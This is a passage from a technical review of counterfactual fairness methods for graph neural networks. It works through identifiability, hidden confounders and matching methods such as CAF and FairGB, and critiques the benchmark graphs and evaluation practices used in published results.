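Model B: income = 30 + 10·s + (1 − 2s)·u

The noise u is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. Models A and B have the same equation for group 0. For group 1, model A adds u to 40 and model B subtracts u from 40. Because u is symmetric around zero, both models predict that incomes in group 1 are normal with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 5, so we can't tell the models apart with any amount of data on incomes and groups.

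The applicant with an income of 34 has u = 4 under both models. If she had belonged to group 1, she would have earned 44 under model A and 36 under model B. If the lender approves applicants with incomes of at least 40, its rule is unfair to her under model A but fair under model B.

A counterfactual is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one answer. The counterfactual here is not identifiable, because the two models correspond to correlations of ρ = 1 and ρ = −1 in Silva's example, and we can choose between them only by making an assumption. De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, argue that many recent methods for generating counterfactuals give promising results but lack identification, which undermines their causal validity.

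GEAR's autoencoder can have the same ambiguity. *Contrastive Mixture of Posteriors for Counterfactual Inference, Data Integration and Fairness* (2021) describes it for autoencoders that, like GEAR's, rebuild data from a latent vector and a group label. A multivariate standard normal distribution stays the same under any rotation. Rotating one group's latent vectors and adjusting the decoder to match therefore gives the same data but different counterfactuals. Models A and B are the one-dimensional case, where a change of sign takes the place of the rotation.

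Links provide some information that a table lacks. If people befriend others with a similar u, the applicant's friends in group 1 would tend to earn more than 40 under model A and less than 40 under model B, so the lender could tell the models apart from cross-group friendships. But this works only if similarity affects friendship the same way within and between groups. A decoder that receives s can also learn that people befriend those with opposite u in the other group, and model B then fits the friendships too.

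### Hidden common causes and a less symmetric prior

In *Counterfactual Fairness on Graphs*, Ling, Jiang and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier generators for using oversimplified causal diagrams and models that are not identifiable. Their own diagram includes hidden confounders, here unrecorded factors that affect both a person's features and their links.

An applicant's school could lead her to both her job and her friends. If this explains why high earners have high-earning friends, and her group doesn't affect which school she attended, her friends should stay the same when we raise her income from 34 to 44. Someone who concluded instead that income attracts high-earning friends would give her richer ones. GEAR's vector h can also influence both features and links, but GEAR gives it a standard normal prior.

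Ling and colleagues replace that prior with a Gaussian mixture, a distribution made of several normal clusters. To see the benefit in the income example, suppose that u now comes from two clusters, with 70% of people near −3 and 30% near 7. The average is still zero, but the distribution is no longer symmetric.

| Incomes in group 1 | Larger cluster (70%) | Smaller cluster (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | Near 37 | Near 47 |
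| Model B | Near 43 | Near 33 |

The lender can now check whether the smaller cluster in group 1 lies above or below the larger one. If it lies above, model B is wrong, and a member of group 0 who earns 37 would have earned 47 in group 1.

A mixture doesn't guarantee this. Two clusters of equal size at −5 and 5 are also symmetric, and if people's hidden factors don't form clusters, the prior describes structure that isn't there. The equations also need restrictions. Without them, an equation could give the highest earner in group 0 the lowest income in group 1, the second highest the second lowest, and so on, and still fit any distribution of incomes. The theorem in *Contrastive Mixture of Posteriors* therefore requires more assumptions than non-Gaussian latent variables. Linear equations are a stronger restriction. According to *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020),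 once the parameters of a linear model are identified, so is every counterfactual it defines.

According to Ling and colleagues' theoretical analysis, the mixture prior makes it easier to recover the joint distribution of the observed data and the hidden confounders. They then train classifiers to give consistent predictions across the generated graphs. They report improved counterfactual fairness on several graph tasks and evidence that the method finds the hidden factors. Researchers can verify this second finding directly only where they added the factors themselves, because the true confounders in a real graph are unknown.

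The problem would be harder if a hidden factor, like the city childhood in an earlier example, also influenced the sensitive attribute. The survey calls the simplest such case the "bow" graph. Even the average effect is unidentifiable in this graph, so a generator would have no reliable starting point for individual counterfactuals.

### Replacing part of the generator

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Graph Counterfactual Fairness Through Fair Representation Learning*, search for real people instead of generating counterfactuals. For each person, their method, FDGNN, finds several others with the same label, the other value of s and a nearby representation, so it needs no assumption about how s produces features and links. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual*, had already proposed a similar search, partly because generated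 counterfactuals can be unrealistic. Such a search does assume, however, that a similar person in the other group shows what the applicant would have been like in that group.

FDGNN also chooses the subgraphs differently. In a segregated network, GEAR's random walk mostly visits people from the applicant's own group. FDGNN makes the two groups equally likely at each step. If the applicant has 12 friends in her own group and four in the other, each of the 12 gets a probability of 1/24 and each of the four gets 1/8. The adjustment can't help someone with no friends in the other group.

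Its causal diagram splits the information about a person into a part related to s and a part unrelated to s, and assumes that the two are independent. But the links affect both parts, and two effects of a common cause are usually correlated, so the independence has to come from training rather than from the diagram. The diagram also has no arrow from s to the links, so it doesn't represent the friends the applicant would have had in another group.

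FairGDiff, the graph generator from *Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention*, takes the opposite approach and recomputes only the links. For each pair of people, the "treatment" is whether they belong to the same group. FairGDiff looks for the most similar pair with the opposite treatment and, if the match is close enough, reverses the original pair's treatment. A learned function then predicts the links from the resulting treatments and the non-sensitive features.

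The target is a graph in which

P(link | same group) / P(link | different groups) = 1

In the earlier friendship example, the two probabilities were 0.3 and 0.1, so the ratio was 3. A ratio of 1 describes the whole graph and doesn't establish what would have happened to any one person's friendships. FairGDiff drops the flip's assumption that s has no effect on links but keeps the one that s has no effect on features. For the applicant in group 0, this gives the record with recomputed friends and an unchanged income of 34, which suits a lender who accepts only effects through income.

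### When the diagram itself is uncertain

All of these methods start from one causal diagram. Causal discovery algorithms can infer a diagram from data, but they often can't determine the direction of some arrows. If savings are independent of race among people with the same income, the arrows could run from race to income to savings, or from savings to income to race. Background knowledge rules out the second direction, because savings don't cause someone's race.

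Zuo, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, show that if the sensitive attribute has no causes in the causal diagram, counterfactual fairness is as achievable with partial knowledge of the diagram as with full knowledge. Without hidden common causes, any feature correlated with the attribute must be downstream of it, so the developer can find the affected features and exclude them. In lending, this might exclude nearly every useful feature.

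In *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, Su, Tan and colleagues (2026) keep the affected features and compute bounds on the counterfactual prediction. Their method sorts features by whether the sensitive attribute s definitely affects them, definitely doesn't, or might. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 0.50 chance of a loan, and her group definitely affects her income and might affect her debt. If changing her group alters only her income, her chance becomes 0.60. If it also alters her debt, her chance becomes 0.66. The bounds are therefore 0.60 and 0.66, and training penalises the larger difference from 0.50, which is 0.16. Ten uncertain features would require checking 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

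Under their criterion, a counterfactual is identifiable only if the facts used to describe the person include nothing that s might affect. For an applicant whose income is on record, this condition fails if group affects income. The bounds cover uncertainty about which features s affects, but the size of each effect comes from a regression on s. They would therefore not reveal the disagreement between models A and B, which have the same arrows. *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues, 2026) also penalises the worst case, but first addresses estimation, so that the counterfactuals become accurate as the data grow.

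An audit can represent uncertainty about the causal diagram without retraining the model. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) run a discovery algorithm on many random resamples of the data, fit a causal model to every diagram the algorithm allows, and compute each person's counterfactual under all of them. This gives a range for the share of decisions that would change.

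One test used 1,000 artificial records with a binary attribute and two features. With no background knowledge, 100 resamples produced 327 causal diagrams, and the variance of a logistic regression's scores across each person's counterfactuals averaged 0.0126. Specifying that nothing causes the attribute reduced the number of diagrams to 109 and the average variance to 0.0006. For a random forest, a less smooth kind of classifier, the variance fell only from 0.0277 to 0.0183. Forbidding any direct effect of the attribute on the first feature made the scores even more stable, largely because that feature then never changed. A narrow range of scores can therefore result from a strong assumption, even an incorrect one.

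Valério and colleagues, like Su and colleagues, work with tabular data. Their discovery algorithm assumes that the records are independent of one another and that no important common cause is missing from the data. A network in which friends influence one another's incomes violates the first assumption, and the hidden confounders that Ling and colleagues describe violate the second. Treating each applicant's subgraph as one record would not restore independence, because friends appear in one another's subgraphs.

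## Can similar people in the data stand in for counterfactuals?

A method can match a rejected woman with a real man who has the same label and a similar background, instead of altering her record, and train the network to represent the two alike. Because the man's record is real, the network never trains on an impossible one. But he is a different person, and his record shows what would have happened to her as a man only if the labels are free of discrimination and the search compares the right characteristics. The main example is CAF (Counterfactual Augmented Fair GNN), the 2023 method by Guo and colleagues.

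### CAF's causal diagram

CAF assumes that two hidden parts determine a person's record. The environment e follows from the sensitive attribute s, as height partly follows from sex. The content c determines the label y and has nothing to do with s. If G stands for the person's features and links, the diagram is

s → e → G ← c → y

In the earlier model x = 2s + u, the environment e is 2s and the content c is u. If y depends only on u, then y is independent of s in the population. But among people with the same x, y and s are related. At x = 5, for example, people in group 1 have a u of 3 and people in group 0 have a u of 5. A network that predicts y from x alone tends to give group 1 higher scores, although its labels are no better. A network that could separate c from e and predict from c alone would avoid this.

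CAF uses one GNN to compute a vector h for each person and treats the first half as c and the second half as e. Nobody can observe the true c and e, so CAF uses matched people to train the network to put the right information in each half.

### Finding matches and training on them

For each person i, CAF runs two searches:

- **Content partners** have the other value of s and the same label. Their c should equal i's.
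- **Environment partners** have the same value of s and the other label. Their e should equal i's.

In both searches, CAF picks the ten people with the smallest squared distance ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖². It uses this distance because comparing people's subgraphs directly would take too long. It repeats the searches every ten training rounds.

The searches need a label for everyone, so CAF first trains an ordinary network and uses its predictions as pseudo-labels for people who have no label. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Graph Neural Networks from Re-balancing*, note that only 100 people in the Recidivism graph have training labels. CAF therefore uses predicted labels to match almost everyone in that graph.

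Training combines three losses:

L = L_pred + α·L_inv + β·L_suf

L_pred is the cross-entropy for predicting the label from c alone. L_inv uses the partners:

L_inv = average over i and k of [ D(cᵢ, cᵢᵏ) + D(eᵢ, eᵢᵏ) + γK·|cos(cᵢ, eᵢ)| ]

Here cᵢᵏ is the content vector of i's k-th content partner, eᵢᵏ is the environment vector of the k-th environment partner, K is 10 and D is a distance. The cosine term pushes c and e to be perpendicular, but that alone would not keep the group out of c. For example, if s is coded as −1 or 1, the vectors c = (s, 0) and e = (0, s) are perpendicular, yet both reveal s. Keeping the group out of c therefore depends mostly on the comparison with content partners.

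L_suf requires h to retain enough information to rebuild the links. It predicts a link between i and j with probability σ(hᵢ·hⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, and compares the predictions with real links and a sample of missing ones. The published formula rewards a high probability for both real and missing links, which is presumably a misprint. No matching loss covers rebuilding the features, although c and e determine those too in the diagram.

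### Results on the credit and bail graphs

The table gives ΔSP in percentage points, then AUROC, averaged over ten runs.

| Graph | GraphSAGE | NIFTY | GEAR | CAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 23.79 / 74.54 | 7.74 / 72.05 | 8.60 / 65.80 | 6.60 / 71.87 |
| Recidivism | 8.60 / 90.50 | 5.74 / 92.04 | 5.80 / 89.60 | 2.29 / 91.39 |
| Credit | 10.90 / 75.60 | 10.65 / 72.89 | 10.40 / 74.00 | 8.63 / 73.42 |

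CAF has the smallest gap on all three graphs. The improvement is clearest on Recidivism, where its ΔSP is less than half of NIFTY's and its ΔEO is 1.17, compared with 4.07 for NIFTY. On German credit, NIFTY's ΔSP has a standard deviation of 7.80 between runs, so its difference from CAF means little. CAF's F1 there is 82.16, close to the 82.35 of a model that approves everyone. On Credit, most of GraphSAGE's gap remains with CAF.

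*Fair Graph Neural Network with Supervised Contrastive Regularization* (2024), which adds two constraints to CAF, calls CAF's loss of accuracy drastic, but the table shows a milder loss. CAF's AUROC is 2 to 3 points below GraphSAGE's on German credit and Credit, and slightly above it on Recidivism.

### The synthetic test

These graphs have no known counterfactuals, so Guo and colleagues built an artificial graph of 2,000 people. They draw s and y independently. Each entry of c is normal with mean y, and each entry of e is normal with mean s. The features are a random linear mixture of c and e plus noise, and two people are linked if the cosine similarity of their hidden vectors, plus a random term, is high enough. Changing s and recomputing everything with the same noise gives the true counterfactual.

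The table shows the counterfactual discrepancy δCF, in per cent, for CAF and several reduced versions of it. Here δCF compares the actual graph with the one in which everyone's attribute is reversed.

| Version | δCF | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 11.76 | 86.89 |
| CAF without L_inv | 10.42 | 94.72 |
| CAF without L_suf | 8.31 | 88.64 |
| CAF without pre-training | 13.47 | 84.72 |
| CAF with matches from labelled people only | 9.72 | 91.98 |
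| Full CAF | 7.12 | 94.58 |

The version of CAF without L_inv uses no matches. Adding them lowers δCF from 10.42 to 7.12, which accounts for 71% of CAF's total improvement over GraphSAGE, so matching contributes more to CAF's result than generated records contribute to GEAR's. The gain in F1 comes mainly from rebuilding the links. Without pre-training, CAF does worse than GraphSAGE on both measures, probably because the early searches use a random representation and return poor matches.

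Guo and colleagues also compared CAF's matches, NIFTY's flipped records and GEAR's generated records with the true counterfactuals. CAF's matches were the closest, though they still differed noticeably from the true ones. However, the researchers measured distances between learned representations, and an encoder that ignores group differences can make even a poor counterfactual look close to the true one. The result may therefore partly reflect the encoders.

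The artificial graph also follows CAF's diagram, in which group has no effect on the label. A person's true counterfactual therefore always has the same label as the person, so restricting the search to that label doesn't exclude anyone who should be included. Guo and colleagues do not report a test on artificial data in which group affects the label.

### When the labels carry discrimination

Guo and colleagues motivate CAF's search with the example of Sarah, who received a low credit score and wonders what she would have scored as a man. The search cannot answer her question because it considers only men who also have low scores.

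Suppose gender has no effect on credit scores, but a lender used to approve men with a score of at least 600 and women with a score of at least 650. A woman with 630 was rejected. Her counterfactual is a man with 630, whom the lender approved. If the label records the lender's decision, CAF cannot choose him because it searches only among rejected men, all of whom scored below 600. It then trains the network to give her the same content vector as theirs. A content vector that stored only the past decision would match every partner's exactly and reproduce the double standard in full.

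*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) starts from situation testing, an existing method that tests for discrimination by finding women and men similar to a complainant and comparing the decisions they received. The search must not match people on the decision itself, because the comparison could then never find a difference.

The same problem arises when the label is a real outcome. Someone may default on a loan because prejudice kept her out of work. She might have repaid it had she belonged to the other group, but CAF would still pair her with people who defaulted. Fairwos and FDGNN also search for people with the same label, so they share this limitation.

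CAF's diagram implies that both groups have the same share of positive labels, apart from chance. But the shares differ in all three graphs that Guo and colleagues used in their tests, according to group counts published by Qian and colleagues. In German credit, 72% of men and 65% of women are good risks. The shares of positive labels are 41% and 34% for the two racial groups in Recidivism, and 78% and 73% for the two age groups in Credit. The differences in Recidivism and Credit are far too large to be due to chance in graphs of this size.

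These differences don't prove discrimination, because selection could also produce them, for example if a bank had accepted clients partly by group and partly by finances. But CAF's diagram doesn't include selection either. Guo and colleagues list the Recidivism label as the bail decision. If that is correct, any bias in judges' decisions would be in the labels CAF matches on.

### Similar to the person or to her counterfactual?

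Matching also requires choosing what to compare. If the search found someone in the other group with exactly the same features and links, their record would be identical to the flipped one. Training the network to treat the two people alike would impose the same invariance as the flip. The match would be realistic, but it would still be the wrong counterfactual if the attribute affects features or links.

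The person in group 1 with x = 5 and u = 3 has a counterfactual with x = 3, but the closest match in x is someone in group 0 with x = 5, whose u is 5. Searching on content alone would find the right person, because content in this example is u. CAF searches on the whole vector h, which includes e. A true counterfactual should have a different e, so this distance penalizes the right matches. Searching only on c would avoid the problem once c was accurate, but CAF needs the matches to learn c. Requiring the same label helps if the diagram is right, because people with the same label then tend to have similar content.

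Alvarez and Ruggieri avoid this by computing the counterfactual first and then searching near it. In their example, a bank rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. Ordinary situation testing would compare her with men who have similar figures. Under their causal model, she would have had a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852 as a man, so they compare decisions for women like her with decisions for men whose figures are close to the counterfactual ones. In their experiments, this detected more cases of discrimination than ordinary situation testing. It could also find discrimination when the decision model was counterfactually fair to the complainant herself, because it checks whether her result is typical of similar people. Unlike CAF, the method needs structural equations, and it audits decisions rather than training a network.

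*Finding Counterfactual Evidences for Node Classification* (2025) likewise searches a graph for real counterfactual nodes without trying to make the classifier fair.

### When good matches are scarce

In a segregated network, few people in one group have records like those in the other. In the earlier example of 10,000 people with 16 friends each, an applicant in group 1 has 12 friends from group 1, but only about eight of the 5,000 people in group 0 would have ten or more friends from group 1. If the distance reflected the mix of friends, her ten nearest matches in group 0 would include all eight, who are among the least typical members of their group. They would be poor stand-ins for her counterfactual if belonging to group 0 would have given her mostly group 0 friends.

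Requiring matches to have the same label can leave even fewer candidates. In Qian and colleagues' Twitter network of professional athletes, the task is to tell basketball players from baseball players, and the sensitive attribute is race. One racial group has 1,627 people with a positive label and the other has 118. Finding ten matches in the smaller group for each of the 1,627 would mean using each of the 118 people 138 times on average. Qian and colleagues did not test CAF on this network.

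Fair-ICD, a method by Wo and colleagues, redirects same-group links to similar people in the other group. It searches for these people using raw features and ignores the label. The matches stand in for a person's neighbours, not for the person herself. The method searches only among each neighbour's most similar people (between 3 and 25, depending on the setting) and may find no suitable match. On Pokec-n, 8,183 users (about 12%) still have no neighbour in the other region afterwards.

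Some failed searches may help. If every search succeeded, all of a person's neighbours would come from the other group, and averaging over them would create a gap in the opposite direction. On Pokec-n, enough searches fail that the average user's neighbours are split almost evenly between the two groups.

Fair-ICD then trains a small network to predict the new neighbours' average features. Like FairSIN, it adds the prediction to the person's own features, so people without good matches also receive a correction.

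With a GCN, ΔSP on Pokec-n was 0.67 for Fair-ICD and 1.22 for NIFTY, a difference smaller than NIFTY's standard deviation of 0.94. With GIN the figures were 1.36 and 3.84, and with GraphSAGE 1.22 and 3.84. NIFTY's mean and standard deviation are identical for GIN and GraphSAGE, so one pair of values may have been copied by mistake. Wo and colleagues measured only gaps between groups and did not include CAF in the comparison.

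### Random partners

FairGB, the method by Li, Dong and colleagues, doesn't look for similar people at all. For each training node, it randomly picks a partner with the same label and the other attribute, or with the other label and the same attribute. It then creates a new node between the two:

x_mix = λ·xᵢ + (1 − λ)·xⱼ

y_mix = λ·yᵢ + (1 − λ)·yⱼ

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the applicant with an income of 34 gets a partner who earns 60 and λ is 0.5, the new node has an income of 47. FairGB draws the new node's links from both people's neighbours in the same proportions. It also gives more weight to combinations of label and group that contribute less to training.

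Li, Dong and colleagues call the partners counterfactual, but a random partner doesn't show what a person's record would have been. The mixing balances the data instead. If every client in German credit got a partner of the other gender with the same label, the 700 good risks would produce 700 pairs of one man and one woman, and the 300 bad risks would produce 300. Men and women would then both have 70% positive labels. This addresses a difference in label rates that CAF's diagram rules out, but leaves every individual label unchanged.

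Li, Dong and colleagues prove that such balance makes labels independent of the attribute in the training data, but predictions can still depend on it. In CAF's diagram, for example, labels are already independent of s, yet a network that predicts from x can favour one group.

The table compares the ΔSP of FairGB with that of simple re-weighting, which only weights each training example in inverse proportion to the number of examples that share its label and group.

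| Graph | GraphSAGE | NIFTY | CAF | Re-weighting | FairGB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 28.17 | 7.74 | 6.60 | 4.80 | 2.19 |
| Recidivism | 3.84 | 5.74 | 2.29 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Credit | 15.91 | 10.65 | 8.63 | 4.63 | 1.61 |

Re-weighting uses no counterfactuals, yet it has a smaller ΔSP than CAF on all three graphs, with almost the same AUROC. A small ΔSP is therefore weak evidence that CAF's matches resemble true counterfactuals. Li, Dong and colleagues report the same figures for NIFTY and CAF as Guo and colleagues, but their ΔSP for GraphSAGE on Recidivism is 3.84 instead of 8.60. Against that baseline, CAF's improvement on Recidivism is about 1.6 points instead of 6.3.

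FairGB's gains are most convincing on Recidivism, where AUROC also rises from 92.07 to 96.21. On German credit, its accuracy and F1 are again close to those of approving everyone. On Credit, the full method has a ΔSP of 3.32 in the ablation by Li, Dong and colleagues, instead of 1.61. In the same ablation, the group weights alone narrow the gap slightly more than mixing alone on all three graphs.

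### Partners from an adversarial network

*Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual and Balance* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents FairCNCB, which returns to generating counterfactuals. Its generator takes a person's features, an attribute value and random noise, and produces features for someone with the other value. A discriminator is trained to distinguish these from real people's features, with more weight given to the smaller group. Another loss penalises the generator if the classifier doesn't give the new node the original label. Each generated node is linked only to the person it came from, so FairCNCB doesn't estimate which friends that person would have had with the other attribute value.

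The discriminator encourages the realism that flipped records lack, but a realistic record can still be the wrong counterfactual for a particular person. A generator could satisfy both losses by replacing each woman with an arbitrary man who has the same label. As with CAF, keeping the label fixed also rules out any effect of the attribute on the label.

Xiao and colleagues report a lower ΔSP for FairCNCB than for NIFTY on German credit (2.23 vs. 15.08), Recidivism (1.94 vs. 3.82) and Credit (3.47 vs. 12.40). The gain on German credit is smaller if one uses the NIFTY result from Guo and colleagues, which is 7.74. When simple perturbations of the features replaced the adversarial generator, FairCNCB's ΔSP rose to 12.50, 6.57 and 8.09 respectively, so the generator does seem to narrow the gaps. Xiao and colleagues did not measure δCF or compare the generated people with known counterfactuals.

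## How far can the published tests be trusted?

The published tests are good evidence that training on flipped records keeps a model's predictions from changing when the attribute is flipped, but much weaker evidence that it makes the model counterfactually fair. The unfairness score measures only the model's use of the recorded attribute, and δCF depends on a causal model chosen by the metric's designers. Three of the most common test graphs began as tables, with no record of who knew whom. The gaps between groups also depend heavily on when training stops.

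### The unfairness score

The unfairness score measures the same property that NIFTY's training rewards. A low score confirms that the training worked, but it can't show that the flip was the right comparison.

Agarwal and colleagues compare NIFTY with FairGCN, an adversarial method that does not take the sensitive attribute as an input. Flipping the attribute therefore can't change the labels FairGCN predicts, so its unfairness score would be zero, but they list it as "N/A".

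| Graph | FairGCN: AUROC | FairGCN: ΔSP | NIFTY: unfairness score | NIFTY: AUROC | NIFTY: ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 75.21 | 38.12 | 1.12 | 70.32 | 15.08 |
| Recidivism | 87.55 | 6.51 | 0.84 | 81.40 | 3.16 |
| Credit | 72.69 | 15.86 | 0.63 | 71.92 | 12.40 |

If its unfairness score were zero, FairGCN would beat NIFTY on both that score and AUROC on all three graphs. But few people would call FairGCN the fairer model on German credit, because its approval rates for men and women there differ by 38 percentage points.

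Agarwal and colleagues also report an instability score, the percentage of test nodes whose label changes when random noise is added to their features. For NIFTY with GraphSAGE on Recidivism, flipping race changes 0.46% of labels, while noise changes 25.66%. If race affects a defendant's other features, her true counterfactual would differ in those features too, and this model is sensitive to them. The 25.66% therefore suggests that flipping race while holding the other features fixed leaves a lot untested. It doesn't estimate counterfactual unfairness, because the noise is random and an effect of race would push features in particular directions.

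### Counterfactuals from a fitted model

GEAR's measure, δCF, recomputes features and links. For Recidivism and Credit, Ma and colleagues compute a person's counterfactual features by adding the difference between the group averages:

xᵢ_CF = xᵢ + (average x in the other group) − (average x in i's own group)

In the loan example, this gives the applicant model A's 44 rather than model B's 36, although both models fit the data. The formula also treats the whole difference between groups as an effect of the attribute, which is wrong if the attribute and the feature share a cause. It produces impossible values for yes-or-no features. If 30% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 are married, a married person from group 0 gets a counterfactual marriage value of 1.2.

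The links come from a second formula:

P(Aᵢⱼ_CF = 1) = σ( cos(xᵢ_CF, xⱼ_CF) + γ if i and j share a group )

The cosine leaves out the sensitive attribute, and Ma and colleagues estimate γ from the data. The formula doesn't include the actual link between i and j. Abduction would carry over whatever else brought the two together, such as the random number v in the earlier friendship example. Here the links are drawn afresh, so a prediction can change just because the person has new neighbours, even if the attribute has no effect on anything.

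The printed formula also produces far too many links. A cosine is at least −1, so any two people from different groups are linked with probability at least 0.27. On Recidivism this would create at least about 24 million cross-group links, whereas the real graph has 149,049. The code presumably reduces the number of generated links somehow, and δCF depends on the method it uses.

Ma and colleagues also report R², which needs no counterfactuals and measures how well a linear regression explains the predicted labels from the proportion of each person and their neighbours who belong to group 1. On Recidivism, GEAR's δCF is about a tenth of the value for NIFTY with a GCN, but its R² is higher (0.038 against 0.025). R² measures only correlation, so it can't replace δCF, but GEAR's large lead on this graph appears only in the measure that relies on the assumed causal model.

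### Artificial graphs

Researchers know the true counterfactuals only in data they generate themselves, and which method does well on that data depends largely on the causal diagram they chose. For example, a graph in which the sensitive attribute affects nothing else would favor NIFTY.

Ma and colleagues tested GEAR, and Guo and colleagues tested CAF, on artificial graphs that match each method's assumptions. These tests have some value because a failure would have been serious. But success on these graphs can't show that the same assumptions hold for borrowers or defendants.

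### Links computed from a table

Agarwal and colleagues built the German credit, Recidivism and Credit graphs from tables by linking people with similar records. They define the similarity of two people as 1/(1 + distance), using the Minkowski distance, a family of measures that includes ordinary straight-line distance. They link two people if their similarity is at least 80% of the maximum in German credit, 60% in Recidivism and 70% in Credit.

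If the maximum refers to a person's closest match, a bank client whose closest match is at distance 1 has a maximum similarity of 0.5. Her threshold is 80% of that, or 0.4, so she gets a link to everyone within a distance of 1.5.

The links in these three graphs come from a similarity rule, not from people choosing friends. Ma and colleagues motivate GEAR partly by the effect of race on people's social relations, but the Recidivism graph contains no social relations. Because the rule is known exactly, a causal model of the links need not be a guess. Given counterfactual features, a researcher could apply the rule again to get the counterfactual links.

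The published description implies that the similarity calculation included the sensitive attribute. The rule compares people's feature vectors, and Agarwal and colleagues define the sensitive attribute, s, as one entry of that vector. They also say that the Recidivism links reflect similar demographics as well as similar criminal records. Unless their released code drops the attribute before measuring distances, flipping it for one person changes her distance to everyone else. Keeping her links fixed then contradicts the rule that created them.

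Suppose a female client's closest match is a man at distance 1.2, and another woman is at distance 1.3. The 80% rule links her to everyone within 1.75, including both of these people. Recording the client as a man removes 1 from her squared distance to the man and adds 1 to her squared distance to the other woman. The distances become 0.66 and 1.64, the limit falls to 1.08, and the other woman is now too far away to be linked.

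The contradiction disappears if everyone's attribute flips at once, because every distance stays the same. The effect of flipping one person's attribute depends on the scale of the features. A difference of 1 in gender adds little to a distance that also includes loan amounts in the thousands, unless the features are rescaled.

The same dataset name can also refer to different graphs. All versions of Credit have 30,000 people, but the number of links is 1,421,858 in the tests by Qian and colleagues, 137,377 in those by Ma and colleagues, and 200,526 in the 2024 benchmark by Dong and colleagues. Results on Credit from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

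### Networks that ignore the links

Links computed from features may add little to what the features already contain. Qian and colleagues counted how many links in each graph join people with different labels. In German credit, 41% of links join a good risk to a bad risk, compared with an expected 42% for random pairs, so knowing a client's neighbours barely helps predict her credit risk. The links in Recidivism are more informative, since 23% join people with different labels, compared with an expected 47% for random pairs, but a model can get much of this information directly from the features.

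Qian and colleagues then compared a GCN and NIFTY with an ordinary neural network that ignores links. The table gives ΔSP in percentage points, then accuracy in per cent.

| Graph | No links | GCN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 7.25 / 71.36 | 36.67 / 71.52 | 4.79 / 70.40 |
| Recidivism | 0.76 / 88.13 | 7.43 / 84.49 | 5.04 / 77.68 |
| Credit | 2.26 / 76.91 | 11.47 / 73.58 | 8.56 / 73.54 |
| Pokec-z | 2.76 / 65.18 | 4.76 / 69.36 | 3.51 / 64.47 |
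| Pokec-n | 6.57 / 67.42 | 7.84 / 70.15 | 5.66 / 65.57 |
| NBA | 4.00 / 67.32 | 2.03 / 72.02 | 6.21 / 62.44 |

The case against the older datasets is strongest on Recidivism. There, a model that ignores the links has the smallest ΔSP and the highest accuracy, about 10 points above NIFTY's. ΔEO is about the same for all three models, between 4.3 and 4.5.

On Credit, the small ΔSP without links is misleading. A model that approves everyone on this graph has an accuracy of 77.88%, an F1 of 87.56 and a ΔSP of zero. The published averages and standard deviations match, almost to the last decimal, five runs in which four approve everyone and the fifth has an accuracy of 73.0% and a ΔSP of 11.3. The only run that distinguished between applicants would then have had about the same ΔSP as the GCN. The model without links still ranks applicants better, with an AUROC of 71.36 compared with 67.61.

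Qian and colleagues write that the network without links beats both NIFTY and FairGNN on every measure for the three similarity graphs. Their table contradicts this for German credit, where NIFTY and FairGNN both have a smaller ΔSP.

On the two Pokec graphs, the links improve the GCN's accuracy by about 3 to 4 points, but NIFTY loses all of that gain. On Pokec-z, NIFTY narrows the GCN's gap from 4.76 to 3.51 points but lowers accuracy from 69.36% to 64.47%. A developer could get a smaller gap and slightly higher accuracy than NIFTY's by ignoring the links. On the NBA basketball network, NIFTY widens the gap from 2.03 to 6.21 points and lowers accuracy by almost 10 points.

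The standard deviations reported with such results reflect variation between training runs, not the uncertainty from testing on few people. The NBA graph has 403 players. Even if all of them were in the test set and the two nationality groups were equally large, a gap between two rates near 50% would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. For German credit, with 250 test clients and an approval rate of around 80%, the standard error would be about 5.5 points. Many of the published differences on these two graphs are smaller than these standard errors.

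Qian and colleagues' two Twitter networks are larger, and their links are real records of one user following another. In the network of athletes, 92% of one racial group and 7% of the other have a positive label, so even perfect predictions would have a ΔSP of about 85 points. NIFTY lowers the GCN's ΔSP from 81.13 to 70.21, but accuracy falls from 95.16% to 88.95%, so the narrower gap comes from making more mistakes. The other network consists of people in computer science and psychology, with gender as the sensitive attribute. NIFTY lowers ΔSP there from 25.24 to 20.89 but raises ΔEO slightly, from 16.04 to 17.52. The neural network that ignores links has a similar ΔSP of 21.43 and a lower ΔEO of 13.08.

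### Choosing the final model

Training runs for many rounds, and researchers must choose which round's weights to keep. They usually do this with validation data, a set of labelled people left out of both training and the final test. Qian and colleagues applied three rules for choosing the round to NIFTY with a GCN on German credit.

| Rule for choosing the round | ΔSP | ΔEO | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
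| Smallest group gaps, among rounds above preset accuracy and AUROC thresholds | 2.58 | 0.63 | 69.20 |
| Lowest validation loss | 8.16 | 4.62 | 69.20 |
| Highest validation AUROC | 5.55 | 1.02 | 61.60 |

The choice of model-selection rule more than triples ΔSP, and the first two rules give the same accuracy. According to Qian and colleagues, the original NIFTY experiments selected by lowest loss for NIFTY but by highest AUROC for the FairGNN baseline, so part of the difference between the two methods may come from using different rules.

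The effect of any one rule is less certain than the table suggests. In an appendix, Qian and colleagues repeat the test on the same graph and get ΔSP values of 1.67, 1.09 and 6.86 for the same three rules. The lowest-loss rule gives the smallest gap in this test, but it gave the largest in the first. Neither test has error bars, and some of the spread probably comes from variation between runs.

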